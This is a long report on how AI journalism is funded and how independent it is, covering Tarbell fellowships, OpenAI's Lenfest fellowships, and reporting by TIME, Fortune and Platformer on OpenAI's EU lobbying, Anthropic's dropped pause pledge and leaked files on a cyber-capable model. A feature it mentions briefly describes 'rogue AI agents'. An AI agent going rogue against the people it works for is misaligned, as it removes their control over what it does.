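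In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund's donation platform, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. Tarbell could easily afford to lose that sum, so the refund is weak evidence of how it would behave if it fell out with Coefficient Giving.

### What fellows receive and where they work

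The Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* sets out the terms for the class that began in June 2026. Fellows take a 10-week course, attend a week-long meeting near San Francisco, and then spend nine months in a newsroom, from September to May. Tarbell pays them $60,000 to $80,000, depending on location. Senior fellows, who need at least five years' experience in journalism or AI, receive $90,000 to $110,000.

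Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* offers the next class higher pay, at $75,000 to $120,000 for 2027–28 and $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows, who will need at least seven years' experience. It also says a placement can last an extra year.

Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. For 2026 it planned 20, five of them senior, whose stipends would cost between $1.35 million and $1.75 million at that year's rates. In September 2025 the Tarbell Center was trying to raise a further $6.4 million for a larger plan that included the fellowship. It aimed to support 10,000 stories by 2030, up from the goal of 1,000 by 2029 in an earlier appeal, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*.

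Tarbell's placements have included Rocket Drew at The Information, Harry Booth at TIME, Aisha Down at the Guardian and Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times. The hosts Tarbell announced for 2025 included Platformer, The Verge and MIT Technology Review, and its October 2026 list of partner newsrooms includes Fortune, NPR and CNBC. Most of the outlets that investigate AI labs have therefore had some connection with Tarbell, whatever their main source of income, and donors have paid for an AI reporter even at The Information.

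In 2025 Tarbell said 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism or had stayed with their hosts for another 12 months at Tarbell's expense. Tarbell has also supported a few experienced journalists through residencies. Nathaniel Popper spent six months of 2024 on one, then joined Bloomberg as an editor, and is now at The Information.

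### Grants for articles and for whole teams

Tarbell also pays for individual stories. In June 2026 it offered $1,000 to $20,000 to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world, for any reporting cost, including their own time. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, listed six subjects that it wanted them to cover:

- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies
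- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in government and the military
- effects on labour
- developments in China

Earlier grants had supported an investigation into the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico published. They had also supported MIT Technology Review's "Power Hungry", on AI's energy use.

A panel of journalists judges the applications. Creative Writing News named five members, including Casey Newton of Platformer and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI. Tarbell had listed both of their newsletters as fellowship hosts for 2025. This makes the panel less independent than a panel of outsiders, though AI journalism is a small field and Tarbell may have trouble finding qualified judges who have no connection to Tarbell.

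In October 2026 Tarbell began giving money to newsrooms directly. It had planned a $500,000 pilot, but announced that it would give at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Crosson, the executive director, discussed the plan with Semafor before the announcement, and Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. According to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, the first two grants were $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video show that Newton and Kevin Roose were starting in partnership with NPR.

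Newsrooms can apply for these grants until December 11, and recipients keep control of all editorial decisions. Tarbell's priorities again include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, along with lobbying, campaign finance and "AI's transformative potential". The grants could make newsrooms more dependent on Tarbell than fellowships do. A newsroom loses one reporter when a fellowship ends, but it might have to close a new show or investigative team if Tarbell did not renew its grant.

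### The NBC News dispute

The dispute began in early August 2025, when OpenAI, defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, served two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on Encode, an AI policy non-profit with three full-time employees, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On October 10, in a thread on X, Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate a critic while California was debating SB 53, an AI safety bill. Fortune (2025) reported the accusation that afternoon.

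*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), published by NBC News on October 15, reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, all connected with the Musk case. The groups considered the demands far too broad and a form of intimidation. A day earlier, in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* in the newsletter Puck, Krietzberg (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

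The reporter was a Tarbell fellow. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell, and NBC had not disclosed this to readers. OpenAI complained to NBC privately, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. Tani (2025) made the complaint public on December 7 in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, writing that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself.

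OpenAI was right about the disclosure. Readers should have known from the start that the reporter's salary came from Tarbell, which had accepted money from the Future of Life Institute, a group with a grievance in the story. NBC later added the disclosure, which suggests that its editors agreed. However, the institute had supplied only a tiny part of Tarbell's income. Its share was probably larger in 2025 than it is now, because Tarbell has raised more money since, but the institute was never the main donor.

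The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that NBC's disclosure named the Future of Life Institute as one of Tarbell's funders. This is usual practice because the institute appeared in the article. But a reader deciding how far to trust a critical story about OpenAI might have found Coefficient Giving's name more useful, because it provides most of Tarbell's money and, as Tani noted, has ties to Anthropic.

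Disclosure also helps people inside a newsroom. Jessica Huseman, editorial director of the non-profit outlet Votebeat, told Columbia Journalism Review that if an outlet published something out of character, its reporters should be able to check the donor list to see whether someone with an interest had just made a large donation. That is harder when a fellow's salary comes through Tarbell, because colleagues would have to check Tarbell's donors as well as their own employer's.

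Crosson told Semafor that OpenAI was "attempting to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings". This was partly unfair, because Kwon had already publicly explained the subpoenas on OpenAI's behalf. But Kwon disputed only their purpose, not that OpenAI had sent them, and Tani's account doesn't mention any factual error that OpenAI asked NBC to correct. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have been examining its own conduct. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

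### Who decides what an article says

Editors at the host newsroom assign and check a fellow's stories. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which then owned The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under those editors, not Tarbell. They would not discuss it on the record, so their account is less convincing than a named editor's would have been. But the Examiner, a conservative publication that strongly criticized Tarbell, also acknowledged that hosts fact-check fellows' work the same way as everyone else's.

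Neither Tani nor the Examiner described a case in which Tarbell or a donor changed an article. Tani wrote that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The critical scoops matter more here, because donors with ties to Anthropic would gain most from coverage that criticised only its competitors. But Tani gave no figures, so it is unclear how often fellows have criticised Anthropic.

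Some of the praise for fellows' accuracy comes from people who support the programme. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell on Manifund. He wrote there that Tarbell's reporters had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he dealt with. His praise was specific and may well be accurate, but his recommendation shows that people whom fellows interview can help fund the fellowship.

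Even when the host has editorial control, a fellow who hopes for a second year may need Tarbell to pay for it, and could avoid a story its donors would dislike even if nobody asks. Staff reporters have similar reasons to please their employers. Hosts can also end a placement that isn't working. Tani disclosed in the article that Semafor took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

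### Who decides which subjects get a reporter

The critics have a stronger argument about which subjects newsrooms cover. They say that donors with a position on AI give struggling newsrooms free labour, and that the newsrooms then publish more about the donors' concerns than they otherwise would. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. The Examiner pointed out that the layoffs were reportedly for financial reasons, while a third party was paying the fellow. Even if NBC's editors were completely independent, the newsroom had one more AI reporter that autumn and fewer reporters on other subjects.

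The choice of reporters also matters. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article from June 2026, argued that an organisation that decides which pitches to fund is "exercising editorial power of the most consequential sort". It said Tarbell's staff make the final decision on reporting grants when the judges disagree. Its argument about selection doesn't depend on its other claim, much harder to defend, that almost any critical coverage of AI is propaganda, and a funder can't answer that argument by promising never to interfere with an article.

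Tarbell's own recruitment material partly supports the critics. When recruiting its 2025 class, which included the NBC reporter, the Tarbell Center told readers of the effective altruism movement's online forum that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Tarbell says on its website that it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The two statements are compatible, since people with very different politics can be concerned about a risk, but an applicant who thought the risks were exaggerated could reasonably have concluded that the programme was not meant for them.

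For 2026, the Tarbell Center changed its wording to say it wanted people who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which could also describe optimists. It still told the forum's readers that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold major labs accountable.

Tarbell was more direct in its appeal to donors, arguing that without outside help newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because they lacked money for long investigations and partly because many journalists doubted that AI could pose large-scale risks. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who understood those risks well. Tarbell therefore openly intends to change which subjects get reporters, and this part of the critics' description will become more accurate as it succeeds.

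It is harder to show how much the coverage has changed. The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But it gave no totals and did not compare fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a great deal about safety and regulation. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. These are familiar subjects in ordinary newsrooms and are not the main worries of people who fear human extinction. A more useful review would compare the same outlet's AI coverage before and after a fellow arrived.

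The subpoena story is weak evidence that donors created coverage. Tani credited NBC with breaking the news, but Fortune had reported Calvin's accusation five days earlier and Puck had followed it up, so at least part of the story would have come out anyway. NBC added the number of groups affected, which made the story harder to dismiss as one man's complaint. Donor money may have helped produce a more complete account of a subject that other newsrooms were already covering.

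Even some people who share the donors' concerns doubt that the programme is needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed Tarbell in November 2025 and noted that there was more technology reporting every day. He wasn't sure that people who wanted to do this work needed fellowships, though he would have been happy to see Tarbell receive more money. Tarbell says the extra reporting mostly covers model releases and funding deals. This is consistent with content studies from before and after Tarbell's founding, which found that coverage focused on company news.

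Paying for other subjects may therefore reduce an existing imbalance, but it also gives one foundation a lot of influence over what gets covered instead. More funders with different concerns would help. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, for example, began as a response to hype rather than to a fear of catastrophe. Both organisations could fund an investigation of the same lab, but they will probably differ over whether to fund stories further from the labs, such as how a welfare office uses an algorithm.

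Tani suggested that editors think twice before hosting journalists paid by an outside organisation with "an ideological point of view". Turning them away would protect a newsroom's reputation when trust in the media is low, but the newsroom would lose a year of a reporter's work, and few hosts could easily pay for a replacement.

### OpenAI's own fellowships

OpenAI also pays for newsroom staff through the AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program of the Lenfest Institute, a journalism non-profit in Philadelphia. In September 2026, a week before Tarbell announced its $10 million, OpenAI pledged another $10 million to Lenfest, doubling its support. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reported that half would come as cash and half as credits for OpenAI's products, and that OpenAI was the round's only funder.

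Unlike Tarbell fellows, Lenfest's fellows help newsrooms use AI and don't cover the companies that make it. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (2026), for instance, profiles Dana Chiueh, who looks at how AI could help investigative newsrooms handle information from their communities. OpenAI therefore isn't paying anyone to write about OpenAI, and its complaint to NBC was not simply hypocritical.

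Yet newsrooms have a reason to avoid offending a company that pays for some of their staff. As senior director of technology at the investigative outlet ProPublica, Ben Werdmuller hired two Lenfest fellows. He wrote that he had no regrets and had never felt he needed to be less careful about AI (Werdmuller (2026), in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*). But he was describing how ProPublica used the technology, and an editor deciding whether to investigate OpenAI would have different worries.

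## TIME and Fortune: two magazines' reporting on AI labs

TIME has hosted Tarbell fellows, and Fortune is on Tarbell's list of partner newsrooms. But both magazines also sell advertising and events to large companies, including some that make or sell AI. Both have published information that a frontier lab would probably have preferred to keep private. TIME obtained European government records showing what OpenAI had asked lawmakers to change, and Fortune revealed an Anthropic model after the company left thousands of unpublished files publicly accessible online.

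### How TIME makes its money

By late 2024 TIME had dropped its website's paywall and shifted from reader income towards business-to-business (B2B) sales, as Ponsford (2024) reported in *Time CEO Jessica Sibley says B2B shift is working for 101-year-old brand*. A year later Sibley, the chief executive, told staff that TIME was now "a diversified, B2B revenue-focused media company".

In that memo, *Three Years of Transformation Toward the Best Version of TIME*, Sibley (2025) expected events and digital products to bring in half of TIME's revenue by 2026, up from 28% in 2023. Advertising revenue had grown by 22% in 2025. Sibley gave no dollar totals and was defending her own strategy, but the shift toward events and digital products is clear enough.

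TIME held 37 events in 2025, up from 11 in 2022. The 2025 events drew 5,400 people, an average of about 146 each, so sponsors must be paying more for who attends than for how many. Of the companies that partnered with TIME on events that year, 91% also spent money elsewhere at TIME, so an offended sponsor could cost the magazine several kinds of income at once. Sibley also listed OpenAI and Perplexity among more than a dozen AI partnerships.

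TIME claims an audience of more than 120 million people worldwide. Because advertisers want a large audience as well as an influential one, TIME has a reason to cover harms that would interest few investors. In January 2023, its correspondent Billy Perrigo reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text, so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic.

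In *From the Editor*, TIME's editor-in-chief, Jacobs (2023), credited Perrigo and Andrew Chow with the magazine's first cover story on generative AI, published in February 2023. Harry Booth, a former Tarbell fellow, and Tharin Pillay also write about AI for TIME. In August 2026 Jacobs announced new AI reporters in London, Washington and San Francisco. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, reported that TIME also planned to relaunch its AI newsletter, In the Loop, and eventually publish it five days a week.

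### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published on June 20, compared those speeches with what OpenAI had told European officials in private. Perrigo used freedom of information requests to obtain documents from the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, about its dealings with OpenAI.

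The documents concerned the AI Act, then a draft law that would hold companies to stricter rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight if they offered AI systems for uses it classed as "high risk". At a meeting in Brussels in June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials three months later, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself.

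OpenAI asked for several specific changes:

- It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed generative AI as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.
- It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.
- It wanted companies to be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for officials to assess each change.

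The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, did not contain the amendment OpenAI opposed. It also created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, and gave them fewer requirements than high-risk systems. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this category. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights read OpenAI's white paper at TIME's request and concluded, "They got what they asked for."

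The records are strong evidence of what OpenAI requested, and TIME published the white paper in full so that readers could check, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for looser rules on large AI providers, so nobody can tell from OpenAI's correspondence which company persuaded the lawmakers, or whether the lawmakers would have reached the same view without lobbying. TIME also called Parliament's version the "final text", although a last round of negotiations remained.

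The charge of hypocrisy is also not straightforward. OpenAI sent the white paper about eight months before Altman's tour and two months before it released ChatGPT. When Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he proposed licences for the most powerful AI systems. Someone could sincerely want that and still think GPT-3 should not face the strictest rules by default. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, made a better criticism when he told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when they proposed making such measures a legal minimum.

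Freedom of information requests are also limited to what a public body has written down or received. They could not show what OpenAI's leaders said to one another about the law, or what lobbyists said in conversations that no official recorded. To learn more about the June 2022 meeting, Perrigo relied on an anonymous Commission source, who said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The process was slow, and readers did not see the white paper until nine months after OpenAI sent it and six days after Parliament voted.

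OpenAI could do little to stop the story, because the Commission held the records and had a legal duty to consider releasing them. OpenAI responded that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

### Anthropic's safety pledge

Perrigo's second exclusive came from Anthropic itself. TIME published the story at 3 p.m. Eastern time on February 24, 2026, according to Issuepedia's wiki record of it, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). According to the story's opening sentence, "company officials" told TIME that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy.

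Anthropic introduced that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability levels at which a model would become more dangerous, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level. Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

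Anthropic announced its new version on the day TIME published its story. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME on the record that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing and the interview suggest that Anthropic gave TIME the story as an exclusive, or at least briefed its reporter in advance.

TIME's headline said that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise. The company's own announcement (Anthropic, 2026) was less direct. It described a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments", never used the word "pause", and spent several paragraphs on what the old policy had achieved before explaining why some of it had not worked. A busy reader could have finished it without realising that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise.

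Anthropic was more open in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) than in the announcement. It acknowledged that the previous version had committed it to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version divided safety measures into plans the company would carry out regardless and recommendations for the whole industry, which it could not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

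TIME published a critical story with the company's help, and its headline was accurate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated that Anthropic had dropped its pledge, and took Kaplan's explanation from TIME. The interview therefore brought Anthropic some unfavorable coverage, but it also got the company's reasons into the first report that many people read.

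Interviews with officials can't settle whether the stated reason was the main one. Kaplan could explain why Anthropic thought pausing alone would be futile. But readers would need internal documents, or employees willing to speak without permission, to learn whether anyone at the company had objected or how much the wish to keep up commercially with OpenAI had influenced the decision. Perrigo's Brussels records, by contrast, showed what OpenAI wanted before it knew the public would read its request.

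Within three weeks of the change, Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had compared the old and new policies in detail. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they pointed out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

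A public document had thus made the pledge much weaker 16 months before TIME reported its end. Karnofsky wrote in his personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had failed to correct that impression.

Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had weakened its plans for protecting future models against theft by governments, but had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first, but became more positive after studying it, partly because Anthropic had promised regular reports on the risks of its models. A reporter would find it hard to reach such a judgment on the day of an announcement, but one who learns the news from the company has a strong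 reason to publish that day.

### The opinion essay and the TIME100 AI

TIME's opinion pages have carried a far more radical attack on AI labs than its news reports have. In March 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter asked for far too little. He argued that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

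TIME's editors were willing to publish Yudkowsky's severe criticism of the whole industry, though they did not necessarily agree with it. His essay is little evidence of how TIME investigates a particular company, because he was an outside contributor making an argument and needed neither leaked documents nor an interview with a lab.

Six months later, TIME released its first TIME100 AI, a list of the people it considered most influential in AI, including Yudkowsky and the heads of the leading labs. Jacobs introduced the list by writing that "Reporting on people and influence is what TIME does best." Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) reported that TIME named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year in December 2025 and praised them for "wowing and worrying humanity".

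TIME's Person of the Year is supposed to recognise influence, good or bad, and DW (2025) noted that Hitler and Stalin had both received the title. DW also noted that TIME had written about AI's harm to the environment and its use in replacing workers. But TIME described the Architects of AI as the people who "imagined, designed, and built" the technology, and its praise for "transforming the present and transcending the possible" reads more like a tribute than a neutral assessment.

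The AI list has a clearer commercial role. To choose the 2025 honorees, TIME's journalists reviewed the year's main AI stories and asked expert sources and industry leaders for recommendations, according to Climate Change AI (2025), a non-profit whose co-founder was on the list. TIME then held a dinner about the list. PepsiCo, Cognizant, the investment firm General Catalyst and the chipmaker Qualcomm sponsored the dinner, according to a release by TIME (2025).

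The most awkward case is Cognizant, a technology services company that sponsored the 2025 dinner. New India Abroad's *5 Indian-origin innovators in annual TIME's 100 AI list* shows that Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, was on that year's list. In 2026 Cognizant sponsored the list itself, with Deloitte and Booking.com. The chief executives of Cognizant, Deloitte's consulting business and Booking.com's parent company were due to speak at a dinner in San Francisco that September, alongside people on the list.

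There is no evidence that Cognizant bought Kumar's place. He runs a large company that sells AI services, and TIME's journalists could easily have picked him on their own. The State of AI made the narrower criticism that TIME has built a business on events for the AI industry and that the list helps attract attendees. TIME had already held AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco in 2026, and planned a TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington for 2027.

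The list isn't uniformly flattering. The 2026 edition included Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence", and A.G. Sulzberger, whose company, The New York Times, was suing OpenAI. A feature on OpenAI published alongside the list drew on dozens of interviews and described departing executives, rogue AI agents and a public backlash. The State of AI called this access reporting worth reading, and a purely promotional project seems unlikely to have produced it.

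### Can readers tell them apart?

A careful reader can usually tell TIME's opinion essays from its reporting. Yudkowsky's essay ran in the magazine's Ideas section with a description of who he was. TIME also labels its own publicity fairly clearly. Its press release for the 2026 list appeared under "Press Room" with "TIME PR" as the author (TIME, 2026).

The list is more confusing because its journalism and commercial purpose overlap. TIME filed the editor's letter introducing the 2026 list, *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026), under "Business", the same section as Perrigo's investigation of OpenAI's lobbying, and classed neither as opinion. Yet the letter's description refers to "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". Editors do not usually describe the powerful people they cover as a community that includes their magazine.

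The same reporters also write both investigations and list entries. Perrigo wrote at least ten entries for the 2026 list, including those on Elon Musk and on Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei (TIME, 2026). Perrigo's exclusive on Anthropic's broken pledge had appeared six months earlier. Perrigo knew the company well and was an obvious choice, and a critical reporter may well write less deferential profiles. But readers who see the same name on an investigation and on a sponsored list may reasonably assume that the two have the same purpose.

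In the summer of 2026, TIME began selling advertisements aimed at AI agents. It makes text-only copies of its web pages, which AI systems can read more easily, and sells one advertisement on each. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* named Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute as two of the first buyers. Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, called the product "an obvious extension of list sponsorship", because AI systems visit in especially large numbers when TIME publishes a new list.

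TIME labels these advertisements as sponsored content. But the text-only copy of Perrigo's story about OpenAI's lobbying opens with a long set of facts and answers about project management that the institute supplied. The institute is not an AI lab and has no obvious interest in the AI Act. A person reading the normal page would not see the advertisement. Someone who asks a chatbot about the story must rely on the chatbot to separate the journalism from the sponsor's message. Howard told Digiday that on most days TIME now gets more traffic from bots than from people.

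### Fortune and the unpublished Anthropic files

Fortune makes money from subscriptions, including group subscriptions for companies, and from advertising, conferences, data and branded content. It is best known for rankings such as the Fortune 500, which lists the largest American companies by revenue. As at TIME, people who appear in its rankings or speak at its conferences may also be subjects of its reporting.

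Its most important AI scoop of 2026 began with some files that Anthropic had apparently forgotten to make private. Anthropic published its blog using an outside company's content management system, which stored images, documents and draft pages and made every file public unless someone marked it private. A person with some technical knowledge could get a list of the files from the system and open them without logging in.

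Beatrice Nolan, a technology reporter in Fortune's London office, had outside experts examine the material. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that the company had never published on its news or research pages. Roy Paz of LayerX Security, a computer security company, separately located and reviewed documents from the same data store.

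Most of the files were of little interest, such as old banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. The draft had headings and a publication date, so it was evidently part of a planned launch. Another document described a two-day retreat at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude features. Dario Amodei was due to attend.

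Fortune told Anthropic about the open store on Thursday, March 26, 2026, before publishing its first article. Anthropic then stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents. Closing it before publication was sensible, because the article would have sent readers looking for the files. There were privacy reasons for caution as well as Anthropic's commercial ones, since the title of at least one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

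Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up the software and said the mistake had nothing to do with Claude or its other AI tools. It described the files as early drafts and said they did not expose customer data or its core systems. It also confirmed that it was training a new model and testing it with a small group of customers. A spokesperson called the model "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date".

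Fortune published two articles late that evening, two minutes apart. The first, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), focused on the security lapse. The second, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), covered the model. According to the leaked draft, Mythos was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and Anthropic feared that such models would find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. It therefore planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software.

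The reporting was strongest on the facts that Anthropic had to concede: the model existed, customers were testing it, and the company had left its plans publicly accessible. Pauwels and Paz could confirm that the files were in Anthropic's store, but they could not test Mythos. The statements about its abilities came from a marketing draft and a spokesperson, so Fortune was passing on the company's own assessment, even though Anthropic had not chosen to release it that night. The leak was unwelcome, but the claim that Anthropic had built its most powerful model yet was unlikely to put off customers.

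The security lapse was less flattering, because Anthropic presents itself as an unusually careful company and had exposed a warning about cybersecurity through a basic configuration mistake. Nolan added that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code, make such exposed files easier to find. Anthropic would probably have left that detail out if it had supplied the launch story to a reporter.

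The method was much faster than Perrigo's requests to the Commission, but it depended on a company's carelessness, which reporters cannot plan for. It also required Fortune to judge which private documents were worth publishing. Reporting the existence of a model that Anthropic considered dangerous was easy to justify. The manor-house retreat was of less public interest, though it showed how Anthropic courted executives who might buy its products. Fortune also wants such executives as readers and conference guests.

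### Fortune's earlier reporting and its newsletter

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment safety team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In May 2024, days after both men left, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, reported that the team had never received close to that share. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

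Kahn relied on sources because the essential evidence, OpenAI's internal allocation of computer chips, was not public. His sources may have been disappointed with the company, but Leike had also written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI had never explained exactly how it would calculate the 20% or when it would deliver it, which made the promise hard to check. Ten months after the announcement, Kahn examined whether the company had kept its word, a useful kind of follow-up that AI coverage often lacks.

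Fortune's newsletter Eye on AI gives Kahn and his colleagues a regular place for that work. An issue typically opens with an essay and then summarises recent news and research, so a reporter can return to an old claim without waiting for a new scoop. Links to Fortune's own AI stories help investigations reach readers who missed them on the website. In 2025 the newsletter's calendar of AI events also advertised Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference, where industry executives speak.

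## Platformer, Hard Fork and the newsletter with a podcast

Platformer is a standalone newsletter business with three names on its masthead. Casey Newton left The Verge to start it in 2020, and he owns it. From 2022 to 2026 he also hosted Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, with Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all appeared on the show. He and Roose now make a similar podcast, Machine Gods, in partnership with NPR, the American public radio network.

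### How the newsletter pays for itself

Newton gives away at least one edition a week and charges for the rest. He told The Rebooting, a podcast about media businesses, that he borrowed the idea from Ben Thompson, who usually gives away the week's best column from his newsletter, Stratechery.

Platformer charged $10 a month or $100 a year at launch and had not raised its prices by September 2025, when it had 200,000 free subscribers and "thousands" of paying ones. Newton didn't give an exact number of paying subscribers, but if 1% of 200,000 readers paid $100 a year, they would bring in $200,000 before fees, which could support a very small newsroom.

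In September 2024 Platformer had 190,196 subscribers, about 35,000 more than a year earlier, and its revenue had risen by about 11%. A year later Newton wrote that growth had slowed. He attributed this partly to leaving Substack over its tolerance of Nazi publications, because the newsletter service had brought him many readers. Substack had also offered to cover up to $1 million in legal fees if someone sued him. He had considered a lawsuit the one thing that could ruin a new one-person business.

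In its first five years, Platformer's income paid for five jobs: Newton's, three editorial jobs and a part-time assistant's. In November 2026, its *About* page listed Newton; Lindsey Choo, who handles links; and Ella Markianos, a fellow. Markianos joined in September 2025 with support from the Tarbell Center, so donors as well as readers have helped pay for the reporting.

Many Platformer readers work for companies that Newton covers. *About Platformer*, an older description of the newsletter, lists executives at Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple among his subscribers. In Platformer's launch post, he encouraged people at tech companies to expense their subscriptions. Some of his income therefore probably comes from the companies he covers, but in amounts too small for any of them to do much damage by cancelling.

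Advertising could give a company more influence, and Newton's rule is unusually strict. Under Platformer's *Advertising Policy* (2026), a company can't advertise if Platformer has written even one column about it since 2020. The excluded companies named in the policy include Meta, Google, Apple, Amazon and OpenAI. Other companies can buy a message of up to 150 words and one image, which runs after the column in the free weekly edition. The Information and TIME, by contrast, do business with companies they cover.

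The rule still allows ads for AI products, such as the one from Atlassian that ran in April 2026. It also gives Newton a small financial reason to avoid writing about advertisers, because his first column about one ends its advertising in Platformer. This matters little for frontier labs, because he has already written about them and can't sell them ads.

According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, he owns no individual stocks, accepts no paid speaking or consulting work from companies he covers, and pays his own way to their events.

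### Scoops sell subscriptions, but most columns are analysis

Newton told The Verge in early 2024 that "the business really is scoops" (*Platformer's Casey Newton on surviving the great media collapse*). He had hired Zoe Schiffer as managing editor around the time Elon Musk was buying Twitter, and their stories about the takeover brought in hundreds of new subscriptions. But scoops are irregular, and some subscribers pay $10 to reward one and then cancel. In 2025 he wrote that revenue followed scoops fairly closely and that he had gotten fewer that year.

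Newton therefore has much the same incentive as The Information to publish what companies want to hide, and no large sponsors to lose, but he has less capacity to do it. Around 2022, when he published about four editions a week, he told The Rebooting that he was "lucky if I can get a scoop a week". In April 2026 he said that most of what he had published was news analysis, with extra details from his own reporting where he could get them.

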